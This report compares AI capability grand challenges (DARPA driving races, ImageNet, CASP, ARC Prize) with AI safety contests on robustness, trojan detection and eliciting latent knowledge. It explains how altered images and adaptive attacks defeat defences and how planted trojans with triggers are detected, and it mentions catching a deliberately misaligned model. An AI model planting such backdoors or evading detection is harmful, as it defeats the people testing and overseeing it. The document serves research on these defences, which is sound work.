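# Why capability grand challenges have outpaced AI safety prizes and competitions

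## What prizes, challenges and benchmarks are, and how the two records compare

A research contest sets many groups to work on one problem and compares their results by a common rule. Artificial intelligence research has had such contests for more than thirty years, under names such as prize, grand challenge, competition and benchmark. Some of the best-known events in the field are capability challenges, which reward making a system do something it could not do before. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held desert races for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005. The ImageNet contest tested programs that recognise objects in photographs. In CASP, a contest for biologists, programs predict the shapes of proteins.

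A safety challenge rewards preventing, finding or explaining harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Researchers have organised such contests since about 2017, on subjects ranging from tampered images to the honesty of future AI systems. Most have produced partial gains, or gains that disappeared when retested.

### Kinds of contest

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) divides prizes by whether the sponsor sets the terms before or after the work. AI research also uses some forms that are hardly prizes.

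- An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever first or best meets stated conditions. DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for the fastest driverless car to finish a course through the Mojave Desert.
- A recognition prize is money or honour that a sponsor gives afterwards for work already done, as with the Nobel Prizes.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems that people have run on it. ImageNet is the standard example.
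- In a government research programme with a sequestered test, an agency scores teams on data that they never see. The teams submit code and the organisers run it. TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested detectors of hidden behaviour in this way.
- A red-teaming contest rewards people for attacking a system, with permission, in order to find its faults. OpenAI ran one for an open model on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and more than 600 submissions came in, according to Durner, one of the participants.

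Real contests mix these forms. ARC Prize, a yearly competition in solving visual puzzles, combines a benchmark, a test hidden from entrants, cash for high scores and separate awards for papers.

Kudymowa and colleagues stress that the sponsor of an inducement prize, unlike the sponsor of a grant, pays only for success and does not have to guess who will succeed or by what method. However, the sponsor has to describe success in advance, which is easy enough for a race across a desert but very hard for "an AI system that is honest".

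### A few terms from machine learning

A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. What it learns is stored as numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training data. Test data are examples held back from training to show whether what the model learned applies to new examples. Each test example usually comes with a correct answer, called the ground truth, which the organisers use to score entries.

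Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs change, including when an opponent changes them on purpose. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Alignment, the broadest and least settled of these terms, is the extent to which a model pursues what its developers or users intend. There is a natural way to score robustness to a stated kind of tampering, but so far there is none for alignment as a whole.

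### What "outpace" can mean

The claim that capability challenges have outpaced safety challenges combines three separate questions, and a contest can do well on one and badly on another.

The plainest sign of progress is a rising score. In the ARC contests, a few worked examples show how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and the system has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The winner in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles and the prize winner in 2024 solved 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Such figures mean little unless we know what guessing would score and what the highest achievable score is. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that random guessing scores 50% on a test with two equally common answers, and that wrong labels in the test data can make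 100% unattainable. A trojan detector that is right 60% of the time on an even mix of clean and tampered models has therefore achieved little, and much less than a puzzle solver that scores 20%, because there is almost no chance of guessing a whole grid correctly.

A score that has stopped rising is also ambiguous. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation, where the best systems' scores cluster near the test's ceiling, from stagnation, where they cluster below it. The paper measures clustering by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce). If this ratio is R, the index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top systems become impossible to tell apart.

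Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The method counts the 10,000 questions as 100, their square root, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues label high. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. But the index uses the best score so far as its ceiling, so a task that no model can do may look much like one that every model can do unless the scores themselves are also considered.

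A model can do well on a test by overfitting, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes as memorising the training examples instead of learning the general pattern. The ARC Prize competition guards against this by publishing 400 training puzzles and keeping 120 others private for the final scoring. A new edition of the test is a stricter check. When the organisers released a second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, the methods from the previous year's competition scored in the low single digits, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). The new puzzles were also harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. The winning score on the private puzzles then rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

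In safety work, the fresh test is often a person, an adaptive attacker who studies a particular defence and designs an attack against it. For software flaws, the fresh test is software with no planted flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help, is a rare case with recorded results on both planted and unplanted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

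A contest may matter mainly because it draws researchers into a subject. The ARC contests attracted 913 teams in 2020, 1,430 in 2024 and 1,455 in 2025. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered across two parallel competitions in 2026, and that the number of papers rose to 708, from 90 the year before. Entries to the AI Alignment Prize, which paid for written work on alignment from 2017 to 2019, fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three. According to the page on the prize at LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, the reasons were a lack of prestige and the time it took to organise.

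Alignment contests do not always shrink, though. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its prize on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it has worked out, even where people cannot check the answer. Entry counts are a crude measure anyway, since a team that submits once and never returns counts the same as one that stays in the field for a decade.

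### Eight contests side by side

This report treats the AI Cyber Challenge below as a borderline case between the two categories. Its purpose is protective, but the flaws it targets are in ordinary software, and the contestants won by building AI that could do something new. DARPA (2024) put the challenge's total prize money at $29.5 million.

| Contest | Years | Purse | Type of score | Outcome |
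|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA driving challenges (capability) | 2004, 2005, 2007 | $1 million, $2 million, $3.5 million | Finishing a course, and time taken; traffic rules in 2007 | No finisher in 2004, five in 2005, six in 2007 |
| ImageNet classification (capability) | 2010–2017 | No cash purse | Share of photographs with the right label missing from the top five guesses | Error fell from about 28% to under 3% |
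| CASP (capability) | Every two years since 1994 | No cash purse | Closeness of the predicted protein shape to the measured one | Near-laboratory accuracy for most targets in 2020 |
| ARC Prize (capability) | 2024–2026 | Over $1 million in 2024, $2 million on offer in 2026 | Share of private puzzles solved; game scores in a newer track | 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 in a year; largest 2026 prize unclaimed |
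| Image robustness contests (safety) | From 2017 | Varied | Accuracy on images that attackers have altered | Leading defences later fell to new attacks |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (safety) | 2022, 2023 | $50,000, $30,000 | Telling tampered models from clean ones; recovering triggers | Partial; top entries in 2023 recovered few of the planted triggers |
| ELK prize (safety) | 2022 | $274,000 paid out | Judges' verdict on written proposals | 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, no complete solution |
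| AI Cyber Challenge (borderline) | 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | Automatic score for finding and patching planted flaws | 54 of 63 flaws found, 43 patched |

Prize money does not explain the differences between these rows well, since ImageNet and CASP paid nothing and changed their fields. The type of scoring explains them better. The four capability challenges measured entries against a finish line or a known answer, whereas the ELK prize relied on judges. The rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to propose a training strategy that survived every counterexample the organisers had described so far. An entry could therefore win by requiring the organisers to think of a new counterexample, even if one existed. The largest award was $20,000, though the rules allowed for $50,000.

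But robustness and trojan contests had numerical scores as well, and their outcomes were still disappointing. A clean score cannot be the whole story.

### The famous cases are survivors

The table, like most discussion of this subject, has a selection bias. It compares the average safety contest with the driving races, ImageNet and CASP, which people remember because they worked, rather than with the average capability contest.

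The record of ordinary capability contests looks much less impressive. Ott and colleagues gathered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and found that only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The database they used may be missing results for some of the others, but many benchmarks evidently attracted only one or two. Of the 1,079 score histories long enough to classify, fewer than half (460) rose more or less continuously, a pattern Ott and colleagues illustrate with ImageNet. Another 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a late jump.

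Cash prizes have a similar record. The economic historian Zorina Khan studied the prize-giving societies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to Kudymowa and colleagues' review for the research group Rethink Priorities, she found that the societies never awarded most of the prizes they offered, and that modern debate relies on anecdotes that may mislead. Recent capability prizes have gone unclaimed too. The Google Lunar XPRIZE, for a privately funded landing on the Moon, expired in 2018 without a winner. No team reached the 85% that ARC Prize required for its grand prize in 2024 or 2025. For 2026, the track's last year, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the top-scoring team regardless of score, although four teams passed 85%. A separate $700,000 prize for the newer ARC-AGI-3 games is still unclaimed.

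Survivorship also makes it hard to credit a contest with the progress that followed it. Faster chips and larger datasets arrived in the same years as the famous contests, and some of the gains would have come without them. The same review cites a 2021 dissertation by Sigurdson, who found no rigorous quantitative study of how large modern inducement prizes affect innovation beyond the immediate solution to the prize problem.

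A fairer comparison would match contests by age and compare typical ones with typical ones, or the best with the best. Among the best, the AI Cyber Challenge compares respectably with the driving races, if it counts as a safety contest. This correction probably shrinks the gap but may not close it, because the safety contests in the table are also the well-known ones, and obscure safety contests may well have done worse.

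### Five candidate explanations

The most common explanation for the gap between the two records is measurability. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work well when a valid solution is easy to verify, and he doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail to write the rules of a technical prize. He is more hopeful about narrower goals, such as catching the malicious actions of a deliberately misaligned model or finding the hidden trigger in a model with a planted trojan. If this explanation is right, safety contests with checkable scores should do about as well as capability contests.

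The presence of an adversary leads to a different prediction, that a safety contest can have an excellent score and still produce gains that do not last. An attacker can study a published defence for as long as he likes and adapt to it, whereas a desert racecourse does not change in response to last year's winning car.

Outside demand affects what a contestant can gain besides the prize. Carmakers and technology companies wanted self-driving and image recognition for their own reasons, and were ready to hire people skilled in them. If there are fewer buyers for robustness or alignment, a prize of the same size will attract less work.

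Safety research is also a smaller and younger field. ImageNet drew on decades of earlier work in computer vision, and CASP ran for 26 years before its 2020 breakthrough. Safety contests may be earlier on the same path. If so, their results should improve as the field grows, even if organisers don't change how they design the contests.

The last possible explanation is that people compare famous successes with average safety contests, which would make part of the gap an illusion. The five explanations are compatible, and some are hard to separate in practice. For example, a goal that is difficult to measure is also difficult to sell, and a field with few buyers tends to stay small.

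## How the driving, image and protein challenges turned a goal into a score

The famous contests owed less to luck than measurability, the first candidate explanation, can suggest. Goals such as "build a car that drives itself" and "recognise what is in a photograph" don't specify how to score an entry, so someone had to pick a racecourse, a list of labels or a formula. Each choice left part of the goal outside the contest.

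### The driving races

The US Congress had set the armed forces the goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) explains how the agency turned this into a rule that fits in a sentence. The prize would go to the fastest vehicle to finish a desert course in under ten hours, with nobody on board or at the controls. (The 2005 rules also banned animals.)

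In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, and none finished. The best vehicle covered about 5% of the course. DARPA's report to Congress gives its distance as about 7 miles, while DARPA (2014) gives 7.5. The lower figure is probably rounded down, since the report also quotes a magazine's figure of 12 kilometres, which is 7.5 miles.

For the second race, in October 2005, DARPA kept teams from rehearsing the route by closing the area around it to them from late July and revealing the exact route only two hours before each vehicle's start. Teams had to enter a complete vehicle, so a clever steering program on a car with poor sensors would earn nothing. DARPA required this because it wanted whole systems that worked at realistic speeds, not only better components.

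The route had room for only 25 vehicles, so DARPA narrowed the field in stages. It received 195 applications, which later accounts sometimes report as 195 entrants. Of those teams, 136 sent in a video of their vehicle. Staff then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a course about 200 metres long. Forty-three teams went on to eight days of trials at a speedway, and 23 started the race. According to DARPA's report, scores at each stage correlated with results in the desert, so the cheap 200-metre test was a fair guide to how vehicles would perform in the expensive 132-mile race.

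Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. Five vehicles completed the 132 miles, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Officials stopped the fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, at sunset with about 50 miles left, to protect the crew of the vehicle following it. It spent the night in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day. Its average speed implies about 13 hours of driving. All but one of the 23 starters got farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

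Producing these scores cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the $2 million prize, and more than 200 people worked on the last two weeks of preparation. The scores measured only whether a vehicle could cover rough ground quickly. DARPA conceded in its report that nobody had built a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments, and that future missions would need vehicles able to work close to people in cities.

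The 2007 Urban Challenge added some of what the earlier score had left out. DARPA staged it in a mock city in Victorville, California, where the driverless vehicles had to negotiate other moving traffic. Scoring on time alone would have rewarded a car for running a stop sign, so the organisers gave points both for time and for following California's driving rules. Six of 11 teams finished. Tartan Racing, led by Carnegie Mellon University, came first and won $2 million of the $3.5 million purse.

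### ImageNet

The organisers of ImageNet built a dataset for their contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the first five years. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had checked the labels. Entrants trained their programs on these photographs, ran them on a second set without labels, and sent the programs' guesses to a server. They learned the results when the competition closed. The organisers released the test labels after the 2010 contest but kept them secret from 2011 onwards.

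A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also show an apple, and it would have cost far too much to label every object in more than a million photographs. The organisers dealt with this by allowing five guesses per photograph and counting an error only when all five missed the label. For N test photographs,

top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum is 0 as soon as one guess is right. A program that misses the label with all five guesses on 164 photographs out of 1,000 has an error of 16.4%.

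At first the organisers also calculated two other scores. One counted only the program's first guess. The other penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

The table shows the winning entries for seven of the contest's eight years. Russakovsky and colleagues give the figures up to 2013, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

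| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two US universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet), University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The drop in 2012 came from a change of method. Until then the leading teams had relied on hand-designed formulas, called features, that summarise the edges and textures in a patch of an image, and had trained a fairly simple classifier on top of them. The Toronto team (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton) trained a neural network that learned its own features from the raw colour values. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and it had 60 million adjustable weights. The team trained it on graphics chips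 and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them.

The runner-up that year used the older methods and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Hand-designed features had apparently stopped improving, at least on this test. Because everyone had trained on the same photographs and was scored against the same hidden labels, better data or an easier test could not easily explain the winner's lead of almost ten percentage points. Other researchers quickly took up the winner's approach. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the three previous years combined, and according to Russakovsky and colleagues the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

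By 2015 the contest's scores were close to their ceiling. *Deep Image* (2015) puts human error on the same task at 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% early that year, outside the annual competition. ResNet was therefore the first contest winner to beat the human figure, but not the first system to do so, contrary to the textbook. The organisers retired the classification track after 2017.

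An average over 1,000 categories can hide large differences between them. The system with 4.94% error made no mistakes in 113 categories, but it missed the label on 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. The top-5 error also doesn't measure whether a system can locate an object in the picture, although the organisers ran separate tracks for that. After they dropped the measure that distinguished bad mistakes from mild ones, mistaking a dog for a ship counted the same as getting its breed wrong.

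### Testing the ImageNet score on new photographs

For almost a decade, researchers tuned their programs against the same ImageNet test photographs. They could have been overfitting to those photographs, in which case some of the improvement in error rates was not real. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images to check this. They took photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, hired workers through the same marketplace and gave them the original instructions. They then tested more than 60 existing models on the new images, from the years before neural networks up to the best of 2018.

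Every model's first-guess accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original photographs went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the Toronto network of 2012 went from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Sampling error with 10,000 photographs is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain these drops.

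If overfitting were the reason, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came out of the longest run of tuning on the old photographs. In fact they lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the relation was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old photographs would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a ten-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, even though they had copied the original procedure as closely as they could. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

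The ImageNet score remained very reliable for deciding which of two programs was better, even after years of reuse, but it was much less reliable as a measure of how often a program recognises an object. The claim that machines had overtaken people rested on one set of photographs, and small differences in how workers filter the pictures can shift a machine's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Recht and colleagues also point out that their experiment was benign, since nobody had chosen the new photographs to fool the models.

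### CASP

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is easy, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that practical results did not support these reports, and that some successes may have been "postdiction", in which predictors already knew the shapes they were predicting. A group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP in 1994 to rule out postdiction.

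*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the CASP organisers about proteins whose shapes they have measured, or are about to measure, before publishing the results. The organisers release only the amino-acid sequence, and contestants usually have three weeks to send back predicted shapes, according to Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. Contestants can't look up the answers because the shapes are unpublished and sometimes not yet fully measured.

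The main score is the GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A computer program lays the predicted shape over the measured one as well as it can. For each amino acid, or residue, it measures the distance between the predicted and the true position of one particular carbon atom. The unit is the ångström, a ten-millionth of a millimetre. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, then

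GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a prediction for a ten-residue protein misses the residues' true positions by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 5.0, 7.2 and 12 ångströms. Three residues are within 1 ångström, five within 2, seven within 4 and nine within 8. The score is the average of those four percentages, (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60.

The four cut-offs limit how much one badly placed residue can lower the score. If the last residue were off by 40 ångströms instead of 12, the score would still be 60, but the older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, would jump from about 5 ångströms to about 13. A contestant who gets most of a protein right and one loose end badly wrong still earns most of the credit, and the assessors can tell such a prediction from one that is wrong everywhere.

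In Lupas and colleagues' rough guide, a score near 20 means a more or less random shape, 50 means the overall layout is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data. Bouatta and colleagues set a higher threshold of 70 for a correct overall layout.

In the first round, predictions for proteins without known relatives were essentially random. The next few rounds brought steady gains, mainly because programs got better at finding a related protein of known shape to use as a template. After the fifth round, in 2002, overall progress largely stopped until 2016 despite continued careful measurement, and some in the field wondered whether they would ever solve the problem.

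Most of the progress came from the statistical idea that if two positions in a protein chain tend to mutate together across many related proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape. From about 2010, better statistical methods could separate these direct contacts from indirect links. In 2017, researchers showed that neural networks could do this even better and could also estimate distances. Several groups used such networks in the 2018 round. AlphaFold, a newcomer from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, scored highest, although it had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

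On the hardest proteins, the best median score was about 40 in 2016, according to Bouatta and colleagues. AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 raised it to 87 in 2020. Across all proteins, AlphaFold2's median was 92.4, up from AlphaFold's 68.5. DeepMind had rebuilt the system as a single network that went from sequence to finished shape, and trained all its parts together. CASP's official ranking adds up how many standard deviations each group scored above the average entry on 92 protein sections. AlphaFold2 totaled 244.0, and the next group totaled 90.8.

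The scores were so good that one assessor suggested the unknown group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could test this with a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had held X-ray measurements of it for almost ten years without being able to work out its shape, so there was no answer to leak. Such measurements can often be solved by starting from a good enough guess at the shape. AlphaFold2's prediction was good enough, and the team readily solved the structure.

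Moult declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlphaFold2's median score of 92.4 is a little short of the 95 that Lupas and colleagues treat as laboratory accuracy, though they too describe it as within the range of experiments. The score rates one fixed shape by the positions of one atom per residue, so it doesn't measure how the chain folds, how the protein moves or what it binds to. AlphaFold2 scored under 70 on five of about 100 targets, and three of those five were parts of larger complexes.

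The organisers have responded much as DARPA did after 2005, giving more weight to what contestants still could not do. Little was left to measure for single chains. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small gain from 2020 to 2022 and almost none by 2024, probably because the predictions already agreed with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* says that predicting the folds of single protein sections is nearly solved, but advises caution with proteins that have no detectable relatives of known shape. In the 2026 round, contestants also predicted how many copies of each chain a complex contains, how antibodies and other immune proteins fit together, and how accurate their own models were. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*,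 a report for the Xinhua news agency, credit a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin with several first places. The team's system runs multiple prediction programs and picks the best result.

General-purpose AI models have begun to attempt the same task. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predict protein shapes reasonably well when they can use databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, mentions a benchmark in which such models beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds on the same problems, but he suspects that they remember much from their training data. Old CASP targets can't settle whether they do, because the answers have been public for decades and the targets no longer work as a blind test.

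### The common task method

The three contests look quite different, but their working parts match up.

| | Driving races | ImageNet | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entrants received | Rules, and in 2005 the exact route two hours before the start | Labelled photographs for training, unlabelled ones for the test | Amino-acid sequences, besides public databases of known shapes |
| What they submitted | A vehicle | Five guesses per photograph | Predicted shapes |
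| What the organisers hid | The route | The test labels | The measured shapes |
| Main score | Time to finish; points in 2007 | Top-5 error | GDT_TS |
| Later rounds | A second desert, then a mock city | Every year | Every two years, with new proteins |

Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement the common task method, or common task framework. The name comes from the linguist Mark Liberman, and the statistician David Donoho made it widely known in 2017. *Self Organizing Supply Chains for Micro-Prediction* (2019) sets out the three parts of Donoho's definition: a public set of training data with the right answers attached, competitors who all try to learn a rule from those data that predicts the answers, and a referee who runs each rule on test data hidden from competitors and automatically reports a score.

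None of the three contests fits the definition exactly. ImageNet's entrants had the test photographs on their own computers and lacked only the labels, and CASP's contestants run their programs themselves. The driving races supplied no set of right answers to learn from. In all three, though, entrants could not know the result beforehand or argue with it afterwards. Each contest was also repeated. Repetition is not among Donoho's three parts, but it mattered a great deal because the first race and the first CASP were both failures by their own scores.

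According to *Data Science* (2025), Liberman defended the method by arguing that many small improvements add up. ImageNet's results after 2012 fit this argument well, but CASP's fit it badly, because its small improvements hardly added up for more than a decade. CASP's basic test was the same in those flat years as in 2018 and 2020, so the test alone cannot explain the jumps in 2018 and 2020. Neural networks were new, and the data had grown enormously. AlphaFold2 learned from a public archive that held about 175,000 measured structures by 2021, and Lupas and colleagues credit decades of work and billions of dollars of public money for such data. CASP contributed a trusted measure that was already in place when a better method arrived, so an outsider with no standing in biology could show within one summer that it had won.

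*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the method to other sciences because researchers have fewer chances to fool themselves when an impartial third party prepares the data and does the scoring. But outside CASP, researchers in science and engineering still mostly test their own methods and report the results themselves, according to *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025).

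A known drawback of the method is that competitors work on the score and neglect everything else. *Position* (2024), which argues for the study of cause and effect in machine learning, explains why this happens. Suppose one team may use any model and a second team limits itself to models that people can understand. The first team can choose any model the second can, and others besides, so the second team can at best match its accuracy. The same holds for a team that accepts any other limit for the sake of safety, unless the organisers also score the quality that the limit is meant to protect.

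One remedy is to publish several scores. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) proposes scoring each method separately on abilities such as coping with noise and with scarce data. Separate scores are more informative but make the winner less clear, and the 2012 ImageNet contest was so persuasive largely because its result was clear. The Urban Challenge's organisers instead combined time and compliance with driving rules into one total, which requires someone to decide how many seconds a traffic offence is worth.

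### ARC-AGI-3 and machine-checked proofs

The ARC contests show how quickly organisers now have to replace a test. At the end of 2025, the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition had solved 24% of the private puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6%, and a system that made a model check and revise its own answers at 54%. These two cost far more to run, at $2.20 and about $30 per puzzle, compared with about 20 cents for the competition entry.

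ARC's puzzles encode colours as numbers. The organisers also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. The private puzzles remained secret, but they resembled the public ones so closely that practice on the public ones probably helped. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much it helped, or whether any company had done this deliberately.

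ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. According to ARC Prize, a player has to explore each game, plan ahead and set its own goals when the aim isn't clear. Some of the games are public, but only hidden ones count for the score. One prize winner in the open competition reported that results on the public games were a poor guide to his place on the leaderboard.

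At the launch, people could solve every game, and the most capable AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's verification of this result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard one. The first score measures the model with equipment that suits it, and the second measures it under the same conditions as its rivals. DARPA never had to choose between these measures, because every team brought its own equipment and the prize was for the whole vehicle. The leading entrants in the open competition have used freely available models that they can run themselves, such as Qwen 3.6.

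In mathematics the score can be exact. In the computer language Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof, and a program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. The check gives a yes or a no, takes little effort, and can be repeated by anyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, together with a Lean version. The conjecture had been one of the central open questions about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. According to the news site GeekRadar, the main result has a proof in Lean.

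A contest with this kind of score needs hardly any of what the earlier ones depended on. The organisers don't have to hide the test, because knowing the question doesn't help and there is no answer to memorise, and they don't need judges or fresh data. The checker also takes so little computation that developers can use it during training to accept or reject millions of attempts. Chollet and colleagues argued at the start of 2026 that AI systems can reliably learn a task if their training data cover the subject and the answers can be verified automatically. Mathematics meets both conditions about as well as any subject could.

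Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. This is manageable for the Unique Games Conjecture because mathematicians had agreed on a precise wording long before anyone had a proof, whereas there is still no such wording for honesty in an AI system.

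## Why robustness scores fall when attackers adapt

Scores for robustness to altered images have not lasted, even though robustness is defined about as exactly as ImageNet's top-5 error. The winning method in the main contest of 2017 scored 95%. About six months later, two researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, and its score fell to 0%.

### Average loss and worst loss

Let f be a model, x an image and y its correct label. L is the loss, a penalty that in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ordinary training and testing aim for a small

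average loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over images and labels drawn from one fixed source, such as photographs from a particular website.

Robustness adds an attacker, who may replace x with an altered image x′ as long as the change is small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition:

worst-case loss = E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ for which d(x, x′) ≤ ε

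Here d measures how far the altered image is from the original, and ε is the largest distance the rules allow. Most contests take d to be the biggest change to any single colour value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and a typical ε is 8 of those steps, or 8/255. The attacker picks the most damaging alteration for each image separately, before any averaging over images. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still gets right.

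The two averages can differ widely. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs correctly, and the rules allow ten alterations of each. For 60 of the photographs, exactly one alteration fools the model, and for the other 40, none does. With randomly chosen alterations, the model is right 94% of the time, because only 60 of the 1,000 altered images fool it. Its robust accuracy is only 40%, because a photograph counts as correct only if none of its alterations fools the model.

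A tester can estimate the average loss from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but sampling doesn't work for the maximum. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten categories, consists of 3,072 colour values. If each value can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, the number of permitted versions of one picture has about 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search for a damaging alteration, and count how often it succeeds. The search can miss damaging alterations, so the reported robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. For a given model, better attacks can only lower that limit. By contrast, the Toronto network's 16.4% error on ImageNet won't change, because it was measured on a fixed set of photographs.

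### Why failed attacks prove so little

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no permitted attack works. Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove this, since the next one could work and disprove it.

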